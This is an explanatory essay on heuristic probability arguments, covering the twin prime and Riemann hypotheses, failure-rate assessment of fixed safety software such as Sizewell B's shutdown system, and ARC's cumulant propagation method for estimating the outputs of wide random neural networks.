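The paper therefore tries an outside standard called accuracy, which is defined for a probability distribution over expressions Y and a quantity X that is easy to compute from each expression. An estimator f is accurate with respect to X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X over the distribution is zero. When X is always 1, this means that the errors average zero. For other choices of X, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimates cannot reduce the average squared error. For example, the expressions might have the form 2a + 3b, with a and b drawn independently from a bell curve centred on 0. The estimate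 3b has an error of 2a, which averages zero but can be predicted from a, so the estimate is accurate with respect to 1 but not with respect to a.

The paper tests this standard on two problems. The first is to find the average product of several correlated quantities that follow bell curves. The answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs, which makes three terms for four quantities and 654,729,075 for twenty. Two arguments might each add up a different set of these terms. The natural way to merge them is linear regression, which requires counting the terms they share. The paper proves that this counting is #P-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logic puzzle. It conjectures that no other fast method merges such arguments accurately either. Approximate merging is feasible when the arguments don't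 overlap too much.

The second problem is the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one multiplies one entry from each row, using each column once, and adds up the products for every such choice. Linear regression on three simple predictors gives accurate estimates, but some are negative for tables with all positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. A more natural estimator avoids the negative values but isn't accurate. After these results, the paper rejects accuracy as the way to make the principle precise. The second result is the more damaging because faster computers would not help. Accuracy restricts only averages over a class of expressions, so an accurate estimator can still give impossible answers for particular members of the class.

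### Proportion, credence or neither

Some of the probabilities in these arguments are proportions. About 0.072 of the numbers near a million are prime, and the estimate of 8,248 twin primes is a prediction about another proportion, which anyone can check by counting. The probability of a single mathematical statement is harder to classify.

SHA-256 is a fixed function that turns any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones. Christiano and colleagues estimate the probability that some 256-bit input produces all zeros by treating the outputs as independent and unbiased. Each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs then has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. But because the function is fixed, such an input exists either in every possible world or in none.

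The 63% is also a proportion, the share of all functions from 256-bit strings to 256-bit strings that produce 256 zeros for at least one input. But nobody picked SHA-256 at random from those functions, just as nobody drew π at random from the real numbers. Applying the proportion to SHA-256 resembles Pollock's direct inference, and it holds only as long as nobody knows of a relevant difference between SHA-256 and a typical function. Pollock's estimate for Bernard, the patient with two positive tests, relied on a similar default assumption.

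For SHA-256, 63% also seems a reasonable credence. But for the twin prime conjecture the argument gives a probability of 1, and after the example of consecutive primes nobody should be that certain. Christiano and colleagues don't require the estimates to be calibrated, so statements that get 0.9 need not be true 90% of the time. A bettor would have to allow for relations the argument missed. Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 2% risk that the argument has missed something important, and would give the conjecture an even chance if it has. Her credence is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. She can't get the 2% from the random model, but she might base it on how often such arguments have failed before, which is the sort of evidence a logical inductor uses.

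A heuristic estimate is best understood as the number that follows from a particular list of arguments when everything not on the list is treated as unrelated, rather than as a proportion or a credence. It uses the same arithmetic as proportions, and people use it to form credences. Two people with the same list should get the same number, whatever their hunches. This is still more a hope than a fact, because nobody has written down the rules for a general estimator, and the two answers for the density of primes show how much can depend on the choice of what to multiply.

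### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

The closest mathematicians have come to proving the twin prime conjecture is proving that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most some fixed number. Yitang Zhang proved this with a bound of 70 million in 2013, other mathematicians soon reduced the bound to 246, and Su reached 186 in 2026 with an internal version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Su told 韩 that better calculations won't remove the obstacle to the last step, down to 2. The proofs use sieves, which strike out the multiples of one prime after another, and sieves alone cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number.

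The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. Michael Winer of ARC asks what the average of λ is over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

If the values were fair coin flips, their sum would typically be about √(2³⁰) = 32,768 in size, positive or negative, and their average would be about 1/32,768 in size. The actual sums are close to this prediction. For example, the first billion values sum to −25,216, while a billion coin flips would typically give a sum of about 31,600 in size.

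The coin model also changes how to use partial information. Suppose somebody computes λ for 1,024 random numbers and finds 64 more +1s than −1s. An opinion pollster would estimate the average as 64/1,024, or about 0.06. Someone who presumes independence assumes these values carry no information about the rest, so they divide 64 by 2³⁰ and get almost exactly zero. If the coin model is right, the pollster's method will typically be wrong by about 1/32, and the other method by about a thousandth of that. Winer points out that the second method could be terrible if the model is wrong. ARC holds that some further argument would then explain the failure and correct the estimate.

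The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for s > 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the function's zeros have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones. This is equivalent to the claim that the sum of λ up to N grows no faster than N^(1/2+ε), for every ε above 0. Sums of coin flips obey the same limit with probability 1. If a zero had real part 0.6, the sum of λ would reach roughly N^0.6 again and again. For N = 2³⁰, N^0.6 is 262,144, which is eight times the typical size for coins.

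Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines and, as Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, existed only in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct, after dozens of people had compiled it and several separately written checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four more checks that found no errors and also cover the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions. The heuristic argument for the same growth rate takes only a few lines, in large part because it presumes that λ has no large hidden pattern,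 which the proof had to exclude.

The theorem still doesn't show that λ behaves like a sequence of coin flips, because a completely predictable sequence can also satisfy the limit. The sums of +1, −1, +1, −1, ... never exceed 1. The values of λ are also related to one another, since λ(2n) is always the opposite of λ(n). Chowla's conjecture is closer to a claim of independence. Its simplest case is that the average of λ(n) × λ(n + 1) tends to zero, whereas for the alternating sequence that average is −1. The full conjecture covers products of any number of values at fixed distances from one another, and it is a separate claim from the Riemann hypothesis. In 2015 Tao proved the case of two values for a modified average that gives each n a weight of 1/n.

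In 1919 George Pólya had asked a different question about the same sum. He noticed that it was never positive from N = 2 up to about 1,500, and he wondered whether this would always be so. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that the pattern must fail somewhere. Minoru Tanaka found the first failure in 1980, at N = 906,150,257, so extrapolating from the first 900 million cases would have given the wrong answer.

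The coin model does better here, but by less than it first seems. The running total of fair coin flips is certain to become positive eventually, so the model correctly implies that Pólya's pattern breaks. But the chance that fair coins would take as long as λ did is only about 1 in 38,000. A number theorist who trusted the model could have taken this delay as a sign of a missed relation, and there is one. The theory of the zeta function shows that the sum fluctuates around −0.68 × √N rather than around zero. For the first billion numbers, that centre is about −21,700, fairly close to the actual sum of −25,216.

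## A safety program that has passed every test: failure rates of fixed software

Number theorists treat a fixed sequence as if it were random. Engineers who certify fixed software have less need to pretend, because the situations in which the software runs really do vary.

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computerised system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Its code, about 100,000 lines, stays the same from one emergency to the next. Engineers call each emergency a demand, and the probability that the system doesn't respond correctly is its probability of failure on demand. At Sizewell B this had to be no higher than 1 in 1,000. Testers put the final version through 5,000 simulated demands to support that figure, as Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) report in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*.

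### Does software fail at random?

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object that such figures misapply methods designed for hardware. Metal parts corrode and crack, so engineers can measure what share of them fail each year. Code doesn't wear out, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur, so on this view its reliability can only be 1 or 0.

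Defenders of failure rates agree that the software itself is not random. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli wrote that a program is simply correct or incorrect, but that it receives an unpredictable series of inputs from its environment. In a mailing list thread called *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor wrote that the environment is random rather than the software, and the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood (2015) answered "Exactly".

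The probability of failure on demand is therefore a weighted share of demands:

probability of failure on demand = sum over all demands d of w(d) × fail(d)

Here w(d) is the probability that a demand is d, and fail(d) is 1 if the program fails on d and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that 10% of a reactor's emergencies are losses of coolant, and that the program fails on 1 in 200 of those and on nothing else. Its failure rate is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, which meets the Sizewell B requirement. At a plant where losses of coolant make up 40% of emergencies, the same code has a failure rate of 0.002 and doesn't meet it.

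This is an indefinite probability. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, interpret it as the share of failures in an infinitely long hypothetical series of demands. It can't be the relative frequency of failure over the reactor's life, because there might be only about 40 demands in that time. It could also be interpreted as Pollock's proportion of physically possible demands. Both interpretations require someone to weight the possible demands. At a power station, the weights come from estimates of how often pumps fail, pipes leak and so on.

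Daniels and Tudor also object that the chance of failure may change from run to run. Suppose a program adds 1 to a counter each time it runs, and the counter returns to zero after 65,535. The program could work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February could run correctly from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, or 35,040 hours, and fail the next day.

Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the usual statistics apply only if each trial is independent of earlier ones. A shutdown device that clears its memory before each demand meets this condition, but the program with the counter does not. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) call the leap-year case a textbook mistake in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, because the testers did not sample all the dates on which the program would run.

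Both replies are correct, but they assume that testers know what the program depends on. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) describes a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not use GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the program soon stopped working properly.

### What 4,603 successes support

If a program fails on a share q of demands, and testers draw N demands independently with the right weights, the program passes every test with probability (1 − q)^N. For q = 1/1,000, that probability first drops below 1% at N = 4,603. Engineers say that 4,603 successes and no failures support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

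More generally, N demands without a failure give an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/N) at confidence 1 − α, which is very nearly ln(1/α)/N. At 95% confidence this is about 3/N, and at 99% about 4.6/N. For Sizewell B's 5,000 demands, the bounds are 0.0006 and 0.00092.

This confidence means that a program with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would have at most a 1% chance of passing; it is not a credence. Suppose companies submit 10,000 programs, of which 9,900 fail on 1 in 1,000 demands and 100 never fail. About 99 of the faulty programs will pass, along with all 100 good ones. So about half of the programs that pass at "99% confidence" have the failure rate that the test was meant to rule out.

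An assessor has to start with some opinion about the failure rate to get a credence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with as little opinion as possible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer gives only even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures.

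### One failure in a billion hours

Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

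Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies that each run for an hour cannot reveal a fault that appears only in the second hour.

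Fixing bugs during testing doesn't lower the failure rate fast enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as testers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the worst bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it lowers the failure rate less.

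Computers are much faster than in 1993, so testers can now simulate far more demands. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that other doubts then matter more. The simulated demands may be unrealistic, or the program that marks each response right or wrong may be faulty, and running the same tests faster does not reduce either doubt.

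### The probability that there are no faults

Engineers sometimes also estimate the probability that a program is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby define a perfect program as one that will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. It may still have harmless bugs.

Perfection is attractive because a perfect program's chance of surviving doesn't fall as demands accumulate. A program that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 of them. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that a program is perfect should be at least 99% sure that it will survive any number of demands.

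A failure rate and a probability of perfection are different kinds of number. A failure rate is the proportion of demands on which the program fails, and it can be 0.001 even if we know everything about the program. But the program either has a critical fault or doesn't, so a 0.99 probability that this one program is perfect has to be a credence, like a credence about a remote digit of π.

Littlewood and Rushby also suggest reading the probability that a program is imperfect as a proportion. They imagine the program as a random draw from all the programs the same development process might have produced, and ask what share of those are imperfect. This is close to Pollock's proportion of physically possible things. But applying that proportion to the program the developers actually wrote requires direct inference, and the answer depends on how narrowly one describes the process.

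### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Sizewell B has a second shutdown system, which is simpler and hard-wired. The reactor stops if either system responds. If each fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, both fail together on 1 in 1,000,000 only if their failures are statistically independent.

This is usually wrong because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each system fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each system then has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if the two systems fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, which is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives 1 in 1,000,000, which is a hundred times too low.

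Littlewood and Rushby found a product that avoids this problem. Let a be the main system's failure rate and b the probability that the backup is imperfect. Their argument has four steps:

1. The pair fails only if both systems fail. A perfect backup never fails, so the pair can fail only when the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.
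3. Perfection is a fact about the backup as a whole, and does not vary from demand to demand. For someone who already knows a and b, a failure of the main system on this demand is therefore no evidence about whether the backup is perfect.
4. The probability that the pair fails on a random demand is therefore at most a × b.

With a = 1/1,000 and b = 1/100, the bound is 1/100,000. Hard demands no longer matter, because the argument doesn't involve multiplying two failure rates.

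In practice nobody knows a and b exactly, and opinions about them may be linked. An assessor who sees the main system fail may suspect that both design teams misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into a number C, the probability of a shared mistake that makes both systems fail for certain. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × a × b

They suggest C = 1/100,000, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If a and b were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

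Shared mistakes do happen. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded the device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

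The product a × b also needs careful interpretation because it combines a proportion with a credence. Leaving C aside, suppose that many reactors with the same two systems face 100,000 demands between them. The expected number of failures is at most one. But under the cautious assumption in step 2, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 100. No long record would show failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000, so we cannot use a record to test that figure as we would an ordinary failure rate.

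### Where the probability of perfection comes from

Critics can fairly ask how anyone arrives at b = 1/100. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, and say they therefore chose a cautious value.

A development method's track record provides little support for the claim that its next program will be free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for the probability that an observer who starts out ignorant should assign to the next project's success. After n successes in n projects, it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If success means perfection, ten successes leave a 1 in 12 chance of a fault in the next program, and it takes 98 to reduce this to 1 in 100. Even then, nobody could be sure that the 98 earlier programs were perfect, because the evidence would show only that no critical fault had appeared so far.

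Mathematical proofs about a program are stronger evidence, but they concern a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

One response is to ask assessors for only the few beliefs that the evidence supports and assume the worst about everything else. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider every probability distribution over failure rates that fits those beliefs and report the least favourable answer.

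Here is a simple case. Assessors have a credence of 0.9 that a program is perfect, and no opinion about its failure rate if it isn't. It has passed 5,000 demands, and they want the probability that it will survive 5,000 more. Let u be the chance that an imperfect version survives 5,000 demands. The probability they want is

(0.9 + 0.1 × u²) / (0.9 + 0.1 × u)

The lowest possible value is 0.974, where u = 0.487 and the failure rate is about 1 in 7,000. At a much higher rate, the program would probably have failed during testing, and at a much lower rate it would do little harm afterwards.

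| Credence in perfection before the tests | Lowest probability of surviving 5,000 more demands |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 |

The assessors no longer need to invent a full distribution, which is an improvement. But the table shows that the answer depends heavily on the starting credence, which the method doesn't supply. Salako and Muhammad also caution that the worst case for one question need not be the worst case for another, and that earlier work found that even small departures from independence between demands can change the results significantly.

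### Machine-learned components

A trained neural network is fixed software too, so its failure rate is also a weighted share of inputs. But most networks make some errors in testing, so the arithmetic for tests without a failure rarely applies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, gives a formula for estimating a small failure rate p to within a margin d:

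n ≥ (z/d)² × p

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the required failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is about half that, estimating the true rate to within 0.0005 takes about 7,700 random tests, and we would expect about four to fail.

The paper also re-weights test results to match the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 10 of 500 test images taken at night and 1 of 500 taken by day. Its overall test failure rate is 1.1%. If a tenth of its actual use is at night, the re-weighted rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%.

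For language models, the usage weights differ from one person to the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same usage-weighted definition of reliability, under which a model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. A chatbot that remembers earlier messages doesn't start each request from the same state, so testers would have to count a whole conversation as one demand. In 2015 Ladkin considered a similar approach for operating systems, treating everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial. He thought it close to infeasible, because almost no such sequence of inputs ever occurs twice, and he saw no practical way to show that future sequences would follow the same distribution as past ones.

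The weights can also change after testing. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a system that pairs an image classifier with a statistical check for unfamiliar inputs. If the check gives a warning, the system assigns a higher probability to switching to a safer mode, even when speed and distance alone indicate little danger.

A network with known critical errors has a probability of perfection of 0, so it could only be the main system in Littlewood and Rushby's argument. The backup would have to be much simpler. If a network chooses a train's speed, a short program that brakes above a fixed limit could plausibly be perfect at that one task. Pedestrian detection is much harder to back up, because a program that could tell when the network had missed somebody would itself have to be good at detecting pedestrians.

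## A neural network with random weights: averaging over weights or over inputs

Engineers who test a shutdown system keep the program fixed and let the demands vary. Littlewood and Rushby also considered the reverse, treating one program as a random draw from all the programs its developers might have written, though nobody can list those programs or say how likely each one was. With a neural network, we can average over inputs or over weights, because the weights are numbers that programmers draw at random before training starts.

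A random-weight ensemble consists of all networks of one architecture, with a probability distribution over their weights. In a small example, each network has one weight w and one input x, and outputs 1 if x is greater than w and 0 otherwise. Suppose w and x are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The event "the network outputs 1" then has four different probabilities.

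| What varies | What stays fixed | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| w and x | nothing | 0.5 |
| w | x = 1 | 0.841 |
| x | w = 2 | 0.023 |
| nothing | x = 1 and w = 2 | 0 |

The first is 0.5 because both numbers are equally likely to be the larger. For the second, 84.1% of the bell curve lies below 1, and for the third, 2.3% of it lies above 2. In the last row, 1 is not greater than 2.

The 0.841 is an average over weights, which physicists call annealed, and the 0.023 is an average over inputs with the weights fixed, which they call quenched. The terms come from metalworking, where quenching hot steel in water freezes its atoms in whatever disorder they are in. The failure rates of fixed software are all quenched averages.

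By Pollock's principle Individuals, restricting the first row to pairs with w = 2 gives the 0.023 in the third row. The usual formula for conditional probability can't give this result, because a normally distributed w is exactly 2 with probability 0 and the formula would divide by 0. Pollock avoids the problem by treating proportions within a class as basic. However, his theory doesn't supply the normal distribution for w, so whoever sets up the ensemble has to choose it.

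The 0.5 is the average of the third-row figures over all values of w, but the figure for any one network may be far from 0.5. In this ensemble, the share of inputs on which a network outputs 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A tenth of the networks output 1 on fewer than 10% of inputs, and another tenth do so on more than 90%.

### What very wide networks have in common

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that theorists of random networks have mostly studied averages over weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plain layered type of network. Suppose each layer has n neurons, and each neuron computes one weighted sum and applies a fixed function to it. That function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

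Each weight is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n. For a fixed input, a neuron's sum has many small random parts, so in wide networks its value across the ensemble follows a bell curve. The values for several inputs follow a joint bell curve, which is fully described by their means, variances and pairwise correlations. Mathematicians call this a Gaussian process. Radford Neal described the limit in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer between input and output, and Jaehoon Lee and colleagues extended it to deeper networks in 2018.

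Averaging over weights gives precise answers about the ensemble of networks. For example, with a fixed input of typical size, the sum at a neuron after three ReLU layers has mean 0 and variance 2 across very wide networks with random weights, so it exceeds 3 in about 1.7% of them.

In a single network, the share of inputs on which the neuron's sum exceeds 3 can be very different from the overall 1.7%. For two unrelated inputs, the neuron's sums have a correlation of about 0.60 across the ensemble, so about 60% of the variance comes from differences between networks and 40% from differences between inputs to the same network. In half of all networks, the sum exceeds 3 on fewer than 1 in 2,700 inputs. If the neuron's average sum is one standard deviation above the middle of the ensemble, the sum exceeds 3 on 1.6% of inputs, and if it is one standard deviation below, on about 2 in a million.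 The overall 1.7% comes mainly from a minority of networks with unusually high averages.

### A circuit with a missed correlation

To estimate an average over inputs for one particular network, we have to use its actual weights. One approach is to follow probabilities through the computation step by step, presuming independence wherever two signals meet. Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail with a small circuit that has three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The following circuit gives the same estimates and the same outputs as theirs:

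- S is 1 if z₁ and z₃ differ.
- A is 1 if S is 1 and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1.
- B is 1 if S is 1 and at least one of z₂ and z₃ is 1.
- The output is 1 if A and B differ.

S is 1 with probability 1/2, and at least one of two inputs is 1 with probability 3/4. Multiplying these gives 3/8 for both A and B. If A and B were independent, they would differ with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. But the circuit outputs 1 on only two of the eight inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 2/8, or 16/64.

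The figures for A and B are both correct, but the last step wrongly treats A and B as independent. Both depend on S, and both are 0 whenever S is 0. They are both 1 on two of the eight inputs, which gives a probability of 16/64, whereas independence would give 9/64. The probability that they differ is therefore 24/64 + 24/64 − 2 × 16/64 = 16/64.

A better estimator would therefore track pairs of signals as well as single ones. Christiano and colleagues built one that tracks whichever correlations someone points out, but it often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

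### Carrying correlations through a network

Wu and colleagues do something similar for neural networks with a method called cumulant propagation. It takes the weights of one network and estimates the network's average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages. The second-order ones are the variances and the covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all 0. The user chooses a highest order K, and the method tracks the cumulants up to that order from layer to layer. For K = 2 it works as follows:

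1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. If the averages and covariances going into this step are right, the new ones are exactly right too.
3. Apply ReLU. Treat each neuron's sum as if it followed a bell curve, and calculate the average and variance of the result from that. Then multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the share of inputs on which the first is positive, and by the same share for the second.
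4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, then multiply by the final weights. The averages at the end are the estimate.

A network with two inputs can serve as an example. The first neuron's sum is x₁ and the second's is 0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂, so each has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. After ReLU, each output has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Each sum is positive on half of the inputs, so the rule in step 3 gives a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, compared with the exact value of 0.145. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. Its sum has an average of 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.432. If this sum followed a bell curve, its average after ReLU would be 0.262.

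The true average is 0.199. Ignoring the covariance would have given 0.329, so tracking it removes about half of the error. Most of the remaining error comes from the bell curve assumption. The first two neurons are off at the same time on a third of all inputs, so their difference is exactly 0 on those inputs, whereas a bell curve gives any exact value a probability of 0.

Both approximations improve as networks get wider. Each sum combines hundreds of neurons, so its distribution is much closer to a bell curve. The correlation between two neurons in a network of width n is also typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at a width of 256. For correlations of that size, the shortcut for covariances is off by about 2%. The shortcut doesn't work for variances because a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so the method calculates variances separately and makes similar corrections at higher orders.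 When Wu and colleagues left these corrections out, the error stopped shrinking as the width increased.

### Accuracy and cost

The usual way to estimate an average output is sampling, or running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. The mean squared error is proportional to 1/N. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so reducing the mean squared error to ε² takes time of order n²/ε², ignoring constant factors.

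Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling. They also prove that a version that stores the higher-order cumulants in compressed form takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster. This second result applies only if ε² is at most of order 1/n², roughly the error that sampling would reach with n² inputs, or 65,536 inputs at a width n of 256.

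Both theorems assume that the number of hidden layers stays fixed as the width grows, that ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and that the activation function is a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, so they do not cover the networks in the main experiments, although Wu and colleagues expect to be able to extend the theorems.

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K ranged from 1 to 4. To find the true averages, the researchers ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. At a width of 256 with two hidden layers, the compressed versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the method did worse than sampling at K = 4. The method also did poorly on narrow networks, where tracking more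 cumulants sometimes made the results worse.

The method becomes less accurate with depth because errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, with L hidden layers, the mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly fit this. Going from two hidden layers to eight would then multiply this bound by 64 for K = 3, while the error of sampling does not grow with depth. Sampling is also easier to program efficiently. The method's advantage was generally smaller when measured in seconds instead of arithmetic operations, although it still outperformed sampling with two hidden layers.

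Cumulant propagation did particularly well on rare outputs. The researchers estimated how often a neuron's sum exceeds 3 after three ReLU layers in networks of width 256, the same event as in the 1.7% example. With K = 3, the method used about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs. If the true probability is one in a million, sampling that many inputs will usually find no cases and give an estimate of 0. About once in 176 attempts it will find a case, and the estimate will be at least 176 times too high. On average, always guessing 0 would be more accurate. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives tested until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. The best alternative estimated the average, variance and lopsidedness of the neuron's sum from samples and extrapolated from those.

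Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that methods of this kind very likely cannot always beat sampling, even slightly. They had conjectured that some such method could always do well enough for its squared errors at successive budgets to have a finite sum. Sampling fails this test because its squared errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum grows without limit. They found methods that pass for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a central version of the conjecture, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample does not affect ARC's weaker matching sampling principle, that such methods can always do at least as well as sampling.

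### A guarantee about the ensemble

The average that cumulant propagation estimates is quenched, since it concerns one network and all its inputs. The guarantee of accuracy also involves an average over weights. In symbols, for some constant c,

average over w of (estimate for w − true average for w)² ≤ c × ε²

Suppose the right-hand side is one in a million, so that the typical error is at most 0.001. Then at most 1% of networks have an error above 0.01. But the bound also allows one network in a million to have an error of 1, and it doesn't help anyone recognise that network.

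If a random number generator has just produced the weights and nobody has looked at them, we can conclude by direct inference that the probability is at least 0.99 that this network's error is below 0.01. This definite probability can change if we learn something about the weights that distinguishes this network from the rest of the ensemble.

For example, a network 256 neurons wide could consist of 128 separate copies of the two-neuron network above, each with its own two inputs. Cumulant propagation with K = 2 would estimate 0.262 for each copy instead of 0.199, which is 31% too high, and widening the network by adding copies would not reduce this error. Almost all of the network's weights are 0, so a random draw would practically never produce it, but a person could easily write it down. The theorems are compatible with this error because such networks hardly affect the average over weights.

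The guarantee for sampling, by contrast, holds for each network separately, including the one made of copies, because the randomness comes from the tester's choice of inputs. An unlucky tester can also draw new inputs and will probably get a better estimate, whereas running cumulant propagation again would repeat the same error because it is deterministic.

Training takes a network away from the random ensemble, so the guarantee no longer applies. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples, and they suggest the missing guarantee as one possible reason. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's researchers compare the result for random networks to part of the base case of a proof by induction. They expect the remaining step of extending it to trained networks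 to be much harder.

### When a circuit beats the odds

The network made of copies misleads the estimator for a reason anyone can identify, so an estimator that accepted such explanations could correct its answer. But this would not work for a network that differed from the ensemble for no reason, so it matters whether such networks exist.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers holds that there is a reason behind any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect there to be an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this informal idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A circuit is reversible if each of its gates gives different outputs for different inputs, so one could run the whole circuit backwards.

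The conjecture concerns circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. A circuit is "avoiding" if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs perfectly, each of these would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output ending in n zeros. We would then expect about 2ⁿ such cases, and the probability of none would be about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 5, 1,024 inputs each have a 1 in 32 chance, so we would expect 32 cases, and the probability of none is roughly 1 in 100 trillion.

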